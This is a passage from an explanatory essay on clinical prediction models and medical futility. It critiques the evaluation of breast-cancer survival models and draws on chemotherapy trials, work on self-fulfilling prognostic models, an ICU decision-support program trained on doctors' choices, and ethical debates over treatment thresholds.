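| Combination of four 2021 models, 2023 | 82.9% | 58.6% | 32% |

The basic version is only 2 percentage points more accurate than predicting long survival for everyone. Even with the best combination, about a third of the patients flagged as short-term survivors lived at least five years.

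These results may also slightly overstate how well the model predicts survival. Arya and Saha describe choosing the genes before they describe dividing the patients into groups. If they used all 1,980 outcomes to choose the genes, some information about the test patients leaked into the model. Even if no gene were related to survival, about 1,200 of 24,000 would pass a 5% significance test by chance, and those genes would seem to predict survival in the same patients.

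Other papers give the 2021 model much better scores. Nasarudin, Al-Jasmi and colleagues (2026), in *An Improved Deep Learning Algorithm for Breast Cancer Survival Prediction*, say it was 91% accurate and identified 80% of short-term survivors. But they print identical figures for METABRIC and a second dataset, so at least one set is probably wrong. *Breast cancer survival prognosis using the graph convolutional network*, a 2023 paper that Arya and Saha co-wrote, says that one version of the model identified 52% of short-term survivors in METABRIC, which agrees with their own new test.

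The second dataset is the breast-cancer part of The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), an American collection. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *MSFN*, retrained the 2021 model on it and reported an AUC of 0.981. They labelled 800 of 1,048 patients as short-term survivors, which would mean that three-quarters died within five years. But TCGA records only about 150 deaths among its roughly 1,100 breast-cancer patients. Most of the 800 were probably still alive at their last follow-up, less than five years after diagnosis. If so, the model learned to predict how long each patient was followed, and the AUC is almost no evidence that it can predict survival.

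In the 2023 paper, the group sizes are nearly reversed, with 239 short-term and 796 long-term survivors. Its model classified 71.5% of these patients correctly, whereas predicting long survival for everyone would have been correct for 76.9%. Neither paper's test counts as external validation, because both teams retrained their models on TCGA patients.

Even if recorded correctly, the label would be a problem for judging futility, because a woman who dies after four years gets the same label as one who dies after four months. If chemotherapy extended a woman's life from one year to four, she would count as a short-term survivor either way, and the label would show no benefit.

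### Newer models and PREDICT

Nasarudin and colleagues' own model, from 2026, reportedly reached 98% accuracy on METABRIC, but their figures are inconsistent. They report that the model found every short-term survivor and that 95% of the patients it flagged as short-term survivors were. That would give a Matthews correlation (a measure of how well predictions match outcomes, where 1 is perfect) of about 0.97, but they report 0.81. They also say they have not checked the model's calibration and that it is not ready for clinical use. The review *Deep learning in multi-modal breast cancer data fusion* describes combining several kinds of data as exploratory and notes that good public datasets are scarce.

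Doctors already use a much simpler tool called PREDICT, a free online calculator developed in Britain. It estimates survival after surgery for early breast cancer from facts such as age, tumour size, grade and lymph nodes. Its third version, from 2024, added the benefits and harms of radiotherapy. Unlike the Arya and Saha model, PREDICT estimates a patient's survival with and without each treatment.

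To do this, PREDICT combines two sources of evidence. Cancer-registry records supply the prognosis, and randomised trials supply the proportion by which each treatment reduces the risk of death. If a woman's risk of dying from the cancer without chemotherapy is *r*, and chemotherapy cuts that risk by a proportion *k*, then roughly

benefit = *r* × *k*

Suppose *k* is a quarter. Chemotherapy then raises survival by 10 percentage points for a woman with a 40% risk and by 1 point for a woman with a 4% risk. A doctor who withheld chemotherapy because of a poor prognosis would therefore be withholding it from the patients it helps most.

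The calculation assumes that *k* is the same for everyone, but it is not always. Some cancers with a poor prognosis resist chemotherapy, and some respond to a drug that did not exist when researchers collected the records. About one breast cancer in six or seven makes too much of a protein called HER2, and these cancers had a poor prognosis until the drug trastuzumab greatly improved it. None of the METABRIC patients with these cancers had received trastuzumab, so a model trained on their data could predict a poor outcome for a woman whom the drug would probably save.

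### Why the model cannot compare treatments

The Arya and Saha model takes chemotherapy as an input, but the difference between its predictions with and without chemotherapy could be a badly wrong estimate of the treatment's benefit, because doctors do not choose patients for chemotherapy at random. *A pathway-based data integration framework for prediction of disease progression* sorts METABRIC patients into groups by disease and treatment. One group had no cancer in the lymph nodes and received no chemotherapy, while another had cancer in the nodes and tumours that did not respond to oestrogen, and received chemotherapy.

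In an invented example, chemotherapy raises survival from 50% to 60% in women with aggressive tumours and makes no difference in women with mild ones. Doctors give it mostly to the women with aggressive tumours.

| | Survived with chemotherapy | Survived without it |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive tumours | 480 of 800 (60%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Mild tumours | 90 of 100 (90%) | 810 of 900 (90%) |
| All women | 570 of 900 (63%) | 910 of 1,100 (83%) |

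Across all the women, survival is 20 percentage points lower among those who had chemotherapy, although the treatment reduced nobody's chance of surviving and improved it for many. A model that includes data on how aggressive each tumour is can avoid mistaking this gap for the effect of chemotherapy. But if doctors also considered something missing from the records, such as how frail a woman looked, the model cannot correct for it. The model could still predict survival well, because receiving chemotherapy is a sign of a more dangerous cancer.

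### Trials that let women skip chemotherapy

Randomised trials avoid this problem by assigning treatment by chance. Several trials have used tests of gene activity in the tumour to find women who do not need chemotherapy. The most widely used test measures the activity of 21 genes and gives a recurrence score from 0 to 100. A higher score means the cancer is more likely to return.

The TAILORx trial (2018) enrolled women with hormone-sensitive cancer that had not reached the lymph nodes, and randomly assigned the 6,711 with scores of 11 to 25 to hormone treatment alone or with chemotherapy. RxPONDER (2021) did the same for women with scores up to 25 and cancer in one to three lymph nodes. MINDACT used a 70-gene test and included about 1,500 women at high risk by the usual clinical measures but at low risk by their genes. An older trial, NSABP B-20, had compared hormone treatment with and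 without chemotherapy, and in 2006 researchers tested its stored tumours.

| Trial and patients | Outcome | Without chemotherapy | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAILORx, scores 11–25 | No distant spread, 9 years | 94.5% | 95.0% |
| MINDACT, low risk by genes only | No distant spread, 8 years | 89.4% | 92.0% |
| RxPONDER, after menopause | Free of invasive disease, 5 years | 91.9% | 91.3% |
| RxPONDER, before menopause | Free of invasive disease, 5 years | 89.0% | 93.9% |
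| B-20, scores of 31 or more | No distant spread, 10 years | 60.5% | 88.1% |

In B-20, the women with the worst prognosis gained 28 percentage points from chemotherapy. That figure is probably too high, because the high-score group was small and the test's developers had used some of the trial's patients to design the score. Still, a gain anywhere near that size makes a high score a strong reason to give chemotherapy.

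RxPONDER shows the difference between prognosis and benefit even more clearly. Without chemotherapy, premenopausal and postmenopausal women had fairly similar outcomes, 89.0% and 91.9%. Chemotherapy improved outcomes by about 5 percentage points in premenopausal women and not at all in postmenopausal women. This may be partly because chemotherapy shuts down the ovaries, which lowers the hormones that feed these tumours. A model that predicted recurrence perfectly would give the two groups nearly the same risk, and nobody could tell from its predictions that only one group benefited from chemotherapy.

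Programs that read pathology slides may make this kind of testing cheaper. Orpheus, which Boehm and colleagues published in 2025, estimates the 21-gene score from a scanned slide and identified scores above 25 with an AUC of 0.89. The score is a more useful target for prediction than five-year survival because trials have linked it to the effect of chemotherapy. But when a woman's estimated score differs from her gene test result, the trials of the gene test do not show which one to follow.

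### Avoiding overtreatment is not a futility dispute

In some of these trials, the chance of benefit is as low as the chances at which doctors call a treatment futile. In MINDACT, chemotherapy prevented distant spread in 2 to 3 women out of 100. In TAILORx, the difference was 1 woman in 200, though a benefit of up to about 2 in 100 remains possible. Someone who applied the definition of quantitative futility mechanically might conclude that chemotherapy is futile for these women.

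Disputes at the bedside differ in what happens without the treatment. A woman in TAILORx who skipped chemotherapy had about a 94% chance of being free of distant spread nine years later, and she avoided nausea, hair loss and a small risk of heart damage or leukaemia. Her chance of benefit from chemotherapy was low because she would probably do well without it. The man of 74 also has a low chance of benefit, but that is because he will probably die even with dialysis, and without it he will almost certainly die.

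The two situations also differ in who decides. The gene tests give a woman a reason to decline a treatment she would probably rather avoid. If she has a MINDACT-like result and thinks a 2 or 3 in 100 chance of benefit is worth the side effects, her doctor can still offer chemotherapy. In a futility dispute, the patient or surrogate wants the treatment and the doctor refuses it. Evidence that women can safely choose less treatment does not show that doctors may withhold treatment from patients who want it.

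The trials also did not test withholding chemotherapy from the patients for whom it would be most controversial. TAILORx gave chemotherapy to every woman with a score above 25, because its investigators thought it would be wrong to assign these women to treatment at random. The good evidence for skipping chemotherapy therefore applies only to patients with a good prognosis.

### A model that costs lives and looks more accurate

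Some doctors withhold treatment because of a poor prognosis. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) give the example of small cell lung cancer, where scores such as the Manchester score are meant to spare patients with a poor prognosis from aggressive treatment. They ask whether a hospital would notice if a policy like this was killing people.

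The paper's main example is radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. To reduce overtreatment, a hospital builds a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumour grows, and gives radiotherapy only to patients with the best predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiation, so the hospital is withholding radiotherapy from the patients who would benefit more from it.

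Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with slow tumours and 100 with fast ones, and at first treats them all. Of those with slow tumours, 60% survive with or without treatment. Of those with fast tumours, 40% survive with treatment and 20% without it. A model trained on these records correctly predicts 60% survival for slow tumours and 40% for fast ones. The hospital then decides to treat only patients whose predicted survival is above 50%.

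| | Treat everyone | Treat only slow tumours | Treat only fast tumours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survivors, slow tumours | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Survivors, fast tumours | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Overall survival | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.60 |

The new policy causes 20 more deaths and helps nobody, yet the AUC rises. The AUC is calculated by pairing each survivor with each patient who died and finding the share of pairs that the model ranks correctly. A pair is ranked correctly when the survivor had a slow tumour and the other patient a fast one, and it counts as half when both had the same kind. Before the change, 100 survivors and 100 deaths made 10,000 pairs. The model ranked 60 × 60 = 3,600 correctly and tied on 4,800, so the AUC was (3,600 + 2,400) / 10,000 = 0.60. After the change, 80 survivors and 120 deaths made 9,600 pairs.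 The model ranked 60 × 80 = 4,800 correctly and tied on 4,000, so the AUC was (4,800 + 2,000) / 9,600 = 0.71.

The model looks more accurate because the hospital acted on its pessimistic predictions and so made them come true. The deaths seem to confirm the forecast, as they did with the coma patients whose treatment doctors stopped. Here, though, the original records were sound, and the harm began only when the hospital used the predictions.

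Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that this is a general pattern. When a treatment helps some patients and harms none, the AUC cannot fall if a hospital gives the treatment only to patients with a good predicted outcome. If the hospital previously treated everyone, any patients who lose a treatment that would have helped them are harmed. In simulations, this happened without extreme treatment effects, and the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1. The proof covers a simple case, with two kinds of patients and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. Real hospitals are more complicated, so the AUC won't always rise, but the simple case is enough to show that a high AUC after a model comes into use is not evidence of safety.

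A model's accuracy can also fall when its use helps patients. Suppose the hospital had treated nobody at first, so that overall survival was 40% and the AUC was 0.71. It then uses the model to find the patients with fast tumours and treats them. Survival rises to 50% and the AUC falls to 0.60. A committee that monitored only the AUC might withdraw a model whose use was saving 20 lives in every 200 patients.

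### Would calibration reveal the harm?

In the harmful case, the model becomes miscalibrated. It still predicts 40% survival for fast tumours, but only 20% of those patients now survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that a model stays calibrated after a hospital starts using it only if treatment decisions don't change, or change only for patients whose outcome the treatment does not affect.

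A hospital could easily misread this warning, because the usual response to poor calibration is to update the model with data from recent patients. The updated model would predict 20% five-year survival for patients with fast tumours, which is correct if they don't get treatment. Its calibration would be perfect, its AUC would still be 0.71, and the case for withholding treatment would look stronger.

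Van Amsterdam and colleagues go too far in concluding that a model that stays calibrated is useless for treatment decisions. They consider only the outcome that the model predicts. In the last column of the table, the hospital treats only fast tumours. Survival stays at 50% and the model stays calibrated, but 100 patients avoid the side effects of a treatment that would not have helped them. The gene-expression trials had the same aim. But identifying those patients required knowing the treatment effect, which the model's predictions of 60% and 40% do not contain.

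### What would justify withholding treatment

There is one situation in which a prognosis can settle the question of benefit. Call a patient's chance of survival with treatment *S*₁ and without it *S*₀. Then

survival benefit = *S*₁ − *S*₀, which cannot be more than *S*₁

If the 74-year-old man really has a 1% chance of survival with dialysis and full intensive care, dialysis can't improve his chance by more than 1 percentage point. For patients who would certainly die without a treatment, *S*₀ is zero, so the survival benefit equals their chance of survival with treatment. This is why predicted survival matters more in intensive care than in breast cancer. But the limit is informative only when *S*₁ is very small. For the fast tumours, *S*₁ was 40%, which would allow a benefit of 0 to 40 percentage points. The limit also applies only to the outcome that the model predicts. A patient who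 has no chance of living five years may still gain two good years, or relief from pain.

In every other case, someone has to estimate the treatment effect itself. The most reliable way is a trial that randomly assigns patients to have the treatment or not and reports the effect separately for patients with good and poor predicted outcomes. Such a trial is ethical only if doctors are unsure whether the treatment helps, and it needs patients' consent, which people fighting for a treatment are unlikely to give.

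Researchers can also test the policy of using a model. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend cluster-randomised trials, which randomly assign some doctors access to the model and compare outcomes for all the doctors' patients. The SUPPORT trial randomised groups of doctors in much this way. Comparing a hospital's outcomes before and after it adopts a model gives weaker evidence, because other treatments may have changed at the same time. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also note that American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI concentrates on predictive performance, and that monitoring this would not detect the harm in their example.

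A trial of this kind would need about 770 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall in survival from 50% to 40%, and somewhat more because patients of the same doctor tend to have similar outcomes. It would need nearly 80,000 to have the same chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 49%. A hospital could therefore rule out a large harm from using a model long before it could show that withholding treatment causes fewer than 1 extra death per 100 patients.

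Where trials are impossible, researchers can try to estimate treatment effects from ordinary records, with models designed to predict each patient's outcome under each treatment. These estimates depend on several assumptions:

- The records must include everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. If doctors avoided giving chemotherapy to frail women and nobody recorded frailty, chemotherapy will look better than it is.
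- Similar patients must have received different treatments. If nearly all women with a certain kind of tumour had chemotherapy, the records can't show how they would have done without it.
- The treatment must mean the same thing in the records as it does now. An estimate for the chemotherapy of the 1990s may not hold for newer drugs.

Researchers can partly check such a model by testing whether it reproduces the results of existing trials. If it found that chemotherapy helped premenopausal women like those in RxPONDER but made no difference for the postmenopausal women, its estimates for other women would be more believable. In futility disputes, the hardest assumption to meet is that similar patients received different treatments, and this assumption already failed for some of the Pittsburgh coma patients.

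## Where the threshold comes from: a system trained on doctors' choices

Even a perfect estimate of a treatment's effect would not settle how small a chance of benefit is too small to justify treatment. Doctors make that judgment whenever they stop life support, usually without naming a figure. In *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process*, Thoral, de Metz and colleagues (2026) tried to infer from doctors' choices how doctors weigh the considerations involved. They then built a program that shows intensive-care doctors how their colleagues would probably decide. Because the program learned from doctors' choices, it predicts what doctors would do, not what will happen to the patient.

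### Twenty-five imaginary patients

The method is a discrete choice experiment, which economists use to find out what people value. People choose between options in made-up cases, and a statistical model estimates how much each feature of the cases influenced their choices. Thoral and colleagues prefer this method to asking doctors for their reasons, because people often make hard ethical decisions by intuition and struggle to explain them.

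Six intensive-care doctors from two Amsterdam hospitals, helped by specialists in choice experiments, listed the criteria they thought their colleagues used. After a pilot, they invited 75 doctors to the final experiment. It was completed by 36 of them, including 26 specialists and 10 fellows, who are still training in intensive care. Each doctor judged 25 imaginary patients already in intensive care, choosing whether to continue life-sustaining treatment, continue it for a one-week trial, or withdraw it.

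The table gives the estimated weights for continuing rather than withdrawing. A negative weight makes withdrawal more likely.

| Criterion | Lowest to highest level | Steps | Weight per step | Effect over the full range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 40 to 85 | 3 | −1.85 | −5.55 |
| Patient or family values | future disability possibly acceptable to most likely unacceptable | 1 | −3.28 | −3.28 |
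| Expected lung impairment | none to severe | 2 | −1.33 | −2.66 |
| Expected heart impairment | class I to class IV heart failure | 3 | −0.85 | −2.55 |
| Frailty at admission | 1–2 to 5–6 on a frailty scale | 2 | −1.08 | −2.16 |
| Expected neurological impairment | little or none to severe | 2 | −0.70 | −1.40 |
| Clinical situation | deteriorating to not improving | 1 | +1.25 | +1.25 |
| Suffering | limited to severe | 1 | −1.14 | −1.14 |
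| Life expectancy before admission | 6–12 months to over 5 years | 2 | +0.49 | +0.97 |
| Tube feeding after discharge | no to yes | 1 | −0.78 | −0.78 |
| Expected kidney impairment | none to dialysis | 2 | −0.38 | −0.76 |
| Further stay in intensive care | weeks to months | 1 | −0.06 | −0.06 |

The last two weights could easily be zero. In terms of odds, each 15-year step in age divides the odds of continuing treatment rather than withdrawing it by about 6. If the patient would probably find future disability unacceptable, the odds fall by a factor of 27, about the same effect as being 27 years older.

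### Scoring a patient

For a new patient, the program adds up the weights for each option, with withdrawal fixed at zero. Call the totals *V*₁ for continuing and *V*₂ for the one-week trial. The predicted share of doctors who would continue is then

e^*V*₁ / (e^*V*₁ + e^*V*₂ + 1)

Take the man of 74, whose age is closest to the experiment's level of 70. Suppose he is deteriorating, moderately frail and likely to need months more in intensive care, and had a life expectancy of 1–5 years before he fell ill. If he survives, his doctors expect mild heart failure, severe lung impairment and permanent dialysis. His suffering is limited, and his daughter thinks he might accept disability. Starting from the model's constant of 7.28, the total for continuing is

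7.28 − 0.06 − 3.70 − 1.08 + 0.49 − 0.85 − 2.66 − 0.76 = −1.34

The trial's own weights give a total of 0.10. The first row of the table shows the resulting shares, and each of the other rows shows the shares after one change.

| | Continue | One-week trial | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 11% | 47% | 42% |
| He would probably find disability unacceptable | 1% | 14% | 86% |
| He is 40 | 55% | 40% | 5% |
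| Using only the specialists' weights | 12% | 35% | 53% |
| Using only the fellows' weights | 6% | 81% | 13% |

The last two rows describe the same patient, but most specialists would withdraw treatment and most fellows would try another week. The fellows' weights come from only ten people, so these shares are rough. Still, the two groups' weights differed by more than chance would explain, most clearly on frailty. The program's prediction of what "colleagues would do" therefore depends on which colleagues' choices it was trained on.

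These percentages are also estimates from the model, not counts of doctors who considered such a case. The criteria allow 124,416 combinations, minus some that the team removed as medically implausible, and the 36 doctors made only 900 choices, so very probably none of them considered this exact case. The program assumes that the weights add up and that every step on a scale matters equally, which the team's own checks found was not quite true of age, life expectancy, and lung and kidney impairment. Thoral and colleagues describe the model's fit as good. Their figures imply that it typically gave a probability of about 45% to the option a doctor chose, compared with 33% for guessing among three options. They calculated the fit on the same choices they had used to estimate the weights, so the model would probably do somewhat worse with new doctors.

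### The missing chance of survival

None of the 12 criteria is the patient's chance of surviving. The impairments are those the patient would have after leaving intensive care, and the life expectancy is from before admission, so the experiment measured something closer to qualitative futility. Doctors in the planning sessions suggested including the expected length of stay, partly as a sign of how severe the illness was, but it made no detectable difference to the choices. A hospital therefore can't enter a prognostic model's estimate of a 1% chance of survival into the program, or use the weights to find the chance at which these doctors would stop.

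The omission also makes the largest weight hard to interpret. A doctor who saw that a patient was 85 may have thought that further treatment was out of proportion at that age, which is a value judgment, or assumed that the patient would probably die anyway, which is a prediction. An experiment that told doctors each patient's chance of survival could separate the two, and would also show where doctors' thresholds lie.

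Thoral and colleagues acknowledge many other limits. The doctors worked in two large urban hospitals, under Dutch law, which lets doctors withdraw treatment they consider futile. The imaginary patients had no diagnosis, and each doctor judged them at a single moment, but real teams reassess patients repeatedly. The experiment left out bed shortages, religion, earlier meetings with the family and experience of lawsuits. Its results can't show why a criterion mattered to the doctors. The team recommends testing the model with the public and patient groups.

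They also warn that the program could reinforce majority opinion, though they think displaying percentages instead of giving advice helps. That seems optimistic, because in the paper's example the screen shows that only 9% of intensive-care doctors would continue, and a doctor in that 9% would probably feel some pressure to give way.

The program avoids the self-fulfilling prophecies of the coma models because its data include no real patients' deaths, but this is possible only because it makes no prediction about the patient. If all 36 doctors were too pessimistic about lung disease, the program would reproduce their pessimism and still predict their choices correctly.

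### Burden, benefit and the break-even chance

Knowing how doctors choose does not show how they ought to choose. One way to set a threshold is to weigh harm against benefit, as with the palliative-care flags. Let *H* be the harm the treatment does to everyone who has it, such as pain, fear and time away from home. Let *B* be the benefit of success and *p* its chance. The treatment is worth trying when

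*pB* > *H*, or *p* > *H* / *B*

The threshold is 2% if success is worth 50 times the burden, and 0.1% if it is worth 1,000 times the burden. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives the man of 74 a 0.5% chance of success. For someone with the first set of values, the expected benefit is a quarter of the burden, so treatment is not worth trying. For someone with the second, it is five times the burden, so treatment is worth trying. The two people can therefore reach opposite decisions from the same prediction without either being wrong about the facts.

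More accurate prediction would help only people whose thresholds fall within the range of uncertainty. If the true chance could be anything from 0.2% to 1.5%, a better estimate might change the decision for someone who values success at about 67 to 500 times the burden, but it would not change it for either of the two people above.

The formula also connects the two doctors' claims in the opening case. Suppose the man would find three more weeks of intensive care as bad as losing three weeks of ordinary life. If success would give him five good years, treatment is worth trying at any chance of success above 1.2%. If it would give him one year on a ventilator, and he values that year at a fifth of an ordinary one, the chance has to be above 29%. So if the man agrees with the younger doctor about his quality of life, the senior doctor's number has to meet a much higher threshold for treatment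 to be worth trying.

When the patient can't suffer, *H* is close to zero and almost any chance is enough. In a foreword to *Ethics, conflict and medical treatment for children*, the philosopher Peter Singer argues that the baby Charlie Gard was either too brain-damaged to suffer or could have been sedated, so it was in his interests to take even a very small chance of a life worth living. If the patient will never be conscious again, and so can't benefit, *B* is zero and no chance is high enough.

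The formula assumes that people can measure burdens and benefits on one scale and that only the patient is affected. It also leaves out the value that some patients and families place on having tried, whatever the result.

### The thresholds people name

McCrary's *Neonatology and the specter of the law* describes a survey, published in the 1990s, in which researchers asked 301 doctors at teaching hospitals in Texas for their thresholds. A fifth of the doctors put the threshold at zero, which taken literally means a one-in-a-million chance would be enough to continue treatment.

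*Medical futility decisions and physicians' legal defensiveness* (1996) reports that most of the Texas doctors would accept a lower chance for patients with more to gain, such as conscious patients, than for patients in a vegetative state, as the formula implies they should. Doctors who were extremely worried about the law did not follow this pattern. They tended to define futility in whatever way gave them the most room to oppose patients who wanted to stop treatment.

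Later surveys also put the question to the public. *Can physicians' judgments of futility be accepted by patients?* compared Japanese doctors with 1,134 laypeople. In *When is it considered reasonable to start a risky and uncomfortable treatment*, Zink, Horvath and Stadlbauer (2021) asked 1,052 people, mostly Austrians and mostly health professionals, what chance of survival they would require before starting a treatment that was risky and uncomfortable.

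| Who answered | Lowest to highest threshold | Typical answers |
|---|---|---|
| Texas doctors | 0–60% | mostly 1–10% |
| Japanese doctors | 0–80% | median 10% |
| Japanese public | 0–95% | median 10% |
| Mostly Austrian respondents, for themselves | 0–100% | 29% chose 33% or less; 34% chose 67% or more |

The Japanese doctors and laypeople had the same median threshold, though 41% of the doctors and 34% of the laypeople named none. They still disagreed about particular cases. When a man with advanced lung cancer wanted more chemotherapy that his doctors expected not to work, 65% of laypeople would have given it, compared with 33% of doctors. Laypeople were also more willing to give dialysis to a brain-dead man of 21 and to operate on a very old woman with dementia. Agreeing on a percentage would therefore not have settled these cases. Doctors gave more weight to medical opinion and quality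 of life, and laypeople to the family's wishes.

The Austrian answers are hard to take literally. The formula implies that someone who requires a 67% chance values survival at only one and a half times the burden of treatment. Few people who would die without treatment can value survival so little, so many respondents were probably thinking about something other than death. They may have been thinking about disability, since 73% would accept no more than a 33% risk of severe disability for themselves. Zink and colleagues also recruited people by email and social media, so the sample may not represent Austrians in general.

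Doctors do not always apply the thresholds in the literature. In *Use of the Medical Futility Rationale in Do-Not-Attempt-Resuscitation Orders*, American doctors in training called resuscitation futile for 91 of 145 patients with such orders. For 32% of the patients whose chance of survival they considered too low, they had estimated that chance at 5% or more. In *Opinion of Polish doctors on the use of futile therapy*, 95% of 323 doctors said that precise criteria and training would make it easier to limit treatment.

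### Doctors, patients or the public

The profession could supply those criteria, and many medical societies and laws already make the professional standard decisive, according to Thoral and colleagues. Doctors know better than anyone what a treatment involves, they inflict its harms, and a shared standard would protect patients from the opinions of whoever is on duty. But medical training mainly improves a doctor's estimate of *p*. It helps with part of *H*, and hardly at all with judging how much a stranger values another year of life. There is also no existing standard to enforce, since answers in a single survey ranged from 0 to 60%.

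The share of doctors who would withdraw treatment is not a reason to withdraw it, so a program like the Amsterdam one does not establish a standard for doing so. *In Favour of Medical Dissensus* (Wilkinson, Truog and Savulescu, 2015) argues that professional agreement is neither necessary nor sufficient for a decision at the end of life. The profession could instead choose a threshold openly and defend it, as researchers on cardiac arrest have done with 1%. That would make decisions consistent, but a patient whose own threshold is 0.1% could still ask why the profession's values should override hers.

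Savulescu would start from the patient's interests. Prince and colleagues report his argument that doctors should presume treatment is in the patient's interest, because they can never guarantee that it will fail and the alternative is worse. In *Just dying* (2013), he accordingly denies that parents who request "futile" treatment are acting against their child's interests. His conclusion follows from the formula when life is very valuable to the patient and the burden is modest, but not when the burden is severe. Singer also sides with parents in most cases, but thinks their wishes should not prevail when treatment means pointless suffering and the chance of survival is at or near zero.

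Most patients may not want a tiny chance either. *The influence of the probability of survival on patients' preferences* (1994) describes interviews with 287 older people, who imagined having a chronic illness and less than a year to live. At first, 11% wanted CPR, but only 5% did after learning that the chance of surviving to leave hospital was 0–5%. Presuming that patients want treatment would have been wrong for most of these people, but a rule against it would have overridden the 5% who knew the odds and still wanted to try. Many patients in intensive care can't say what they want, and Prince and colleagues cite research in which surrogates misjudged the patient's wishes in a third to a half of cases. Respecting the father's values therefore includes asking his daughter how she knows that he would take a one-in-a-hundred chance.

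A third proposal uses public opinion to decide which requests are reasonable. Wilkinson and Savulescu (2019), in *Current controversies and irresolvable disagreement*, apply it to Vincent Lambert, a Frenchman in a vegetative state whose wife and parents fought in court for years over whether to stop his tube feeding. They argue that societies will never agree on such cases and don't need to. If reasonable people disagree about whether a treatment benefits the patient, doctors should follow the patient's own values. In one survey they cite, 40% of respondents supported withdrawing treatment from patients in a vegetative state, 18% opposed it and the rest were mostly unsure. Prince and colleagues suggest that a hospital could survey its community and have an AI model compare each dispute with the results.

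It is hard to decide how many people must share a view before it counts as reasonable. If 18% is enough, the Japanese survey would protect nearly every request, since 17% of the laypeople who named a threshold chose zero. Requiring a majority would defeat the purpose of tolerating disagreement. Surveys are better for showing that a request is not eccentric than that it is unreasonable, because a rare religious belief may be sincere and carefully considered. *Dealing With Conflicts in Medical Decisions* objects that Savulescu and Wilkinson's approach concentrates on disagreement within the medical team and gives too little credit to what parents say. As the paper describes their view, a treatment decision can go ahead if at least one team member supports it after careful thought, so a family's values may count only if a clinician happens to share them.

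### When the real reason is scarcity

Savulescu does not conclude that patients should have every treatment they want. He thinks limited resources are a better reason to refuse than the patient's interests. In the formula, this means adding the loss to other people, *C*, to the burden on the patient:

*p* > (*H* + *C*) / *B*

Suppose an intensive-care bed would raise the man's chance of survival by 0.5 percentage points and another patient's by 30. Giving the bed to the other patient would save 60 times as many lives on average. If the bed would otherwise be empty, *C* is much smaller. A threshold based on scarcity can therefore change from one day to the next while the patient's prognosis stays the same, which is a good reason not to call treatment that falls below it futile.

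A threshold based on cost would be different. Wilkinson and Savulescu note that Britain's National Health Service commonly uses a limit of £20,000–30,000 for each year of healthy life that a new treatment adds. Suppose the man's further treatment would cost £40,000 and success would give him four healthy years. At a 1% chance of success, each year gained would cost £1 million. To meet the £30,000 limit, his chance would have to be at least one in three. Anyone who defends a 1% futility threshold on grounds of cost has to explain why it allows so much more spending per healthy year than the limit for new treatments.

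Limiting treatment this way raises serious objections. Patients with severe disabilities may lose treatment because of them, and many people regard some care, such as feeding, as a minimum that everyone should have. Wilkinson and Savulescu present these objections without claiming to settle them, but they point out that doctors already widely withhold dialysis from patients in a vegetative state, though dialysis costs about a third as much as these patients' nursing care. The savings from a strict rule may also be small, as they were in the SUPPORT simulation. And if patients may pay for treatment themselves, as Wilkinson and Savulescu would allow, survival will sometimes depend on wealth or on donations like those Charlie Gard's parents raised.

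Software could estimate costs and chances of success, but it also has to combine them sensibly. Prince and colleagues suggest ranking patients on each and multiplying the two ranks. Ranking discards the size of the differences between patients. Three patients with chances of 1%, 2% and 60% would get the same ranks as three with 58%, 59% and 60%, although choosing within the first group is very different from choosing within the second.

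Prince and colleagues warn that doctors sometimes call a treatment futile when their main objection is its cost. A family who hears "futile" will think nothing could have helped. If the doctor says that the treatment has a small chance of working but the hospital will not pay for it, the family can question the policy, look for another hospital or try to raise the money.

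## How a prediction enters a dispute: Texas and other procedures

When a family and a doctor cannot agree about life support, someone else usually has to review or decide the matter: a hospital committee in Texas, a tribunal in Ontario or a judge in England. They answer different questions, so the same prediction could matter a great deal in one place and very little in another.

Prince and colleagues call the use of AI in futility decisions "largely nascent and theoretical", so the best guide to how committees and courts would treat a model's output is the questions they already have to answer.

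### The argument for using a model

Prince and colleagues argue that a model could correct mistakes on both sides. A doctor may exaggerate how certain death is, and so withhold a treatment that the patient could reasonably value. A family may expect treatment to help when it almost certainly won't. If the senior doctor gives the man of 74 a 1% chance, his daughter gives him 30% and a well-tested model predicts 8%, the doctor and the daughter both have a reason to reconsider. Prince and colleagues imagine an online tool with a table of the prognosis, the goals of treatment and each side's position, so that everyone can see which disagreements are factual.

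They also think accurate predictions could help separate reasonable from unreasonable disagreement. This works for beliefs about the chance of survival, such as the daughter's estimate of 30%, but not for her view that even a 1% chance is worth taking.

Finally, they claim that if professionals have already agreed on a threshold for refusing a treatment, better predictions would give them a firmer basis for applying it. Such agreement is rare outside cardiac arrest.

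The argument requires a model to be at least as accurate as current practice, though Prince and colleagues call accuracy necessary but not sufficient. Hospitals may also need to train and validate the model on local data, and they should test it in real use because a doctor can misread or distrust an accurate output. Doctors or courts must keep the final responsibility.

Matching current practice is a low standard for refusing treatment, as the Brazilian doctors' errors showed. A requirement of human responsibility is also easy to meet, because a doctor who signs whatever the model suggests is formally responsible. Prince and colleagues acknowledge that doctors may be tempted to defer in this way.

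Prince and colleagues also worry that a model could turn a two-sided dispute into a three-sided one. Suppose the doctor's estimate is 1% and the model's is 6%. They suggest that a hospital that gives priority to medical opinion might give most weight to whichever has proved more accurate. In a hospital that gives priority to the patient's wishes, the model's estimate would matter much less, though a low one could be a reason to ask the family to reconsider.

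A hospital could instead allow refusal only when the doctor and the model both put the chance below the threshold. Suppose that, of every 1,000 patients whom treatment would save, the doctor and the model each wrongly put 20 below the threshold. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be wrong about fewer than one of the 1,000 on average. But a model that learned from doctors' past decisions may make many of the same mistakes, and then the rule would protect far fewer patients.

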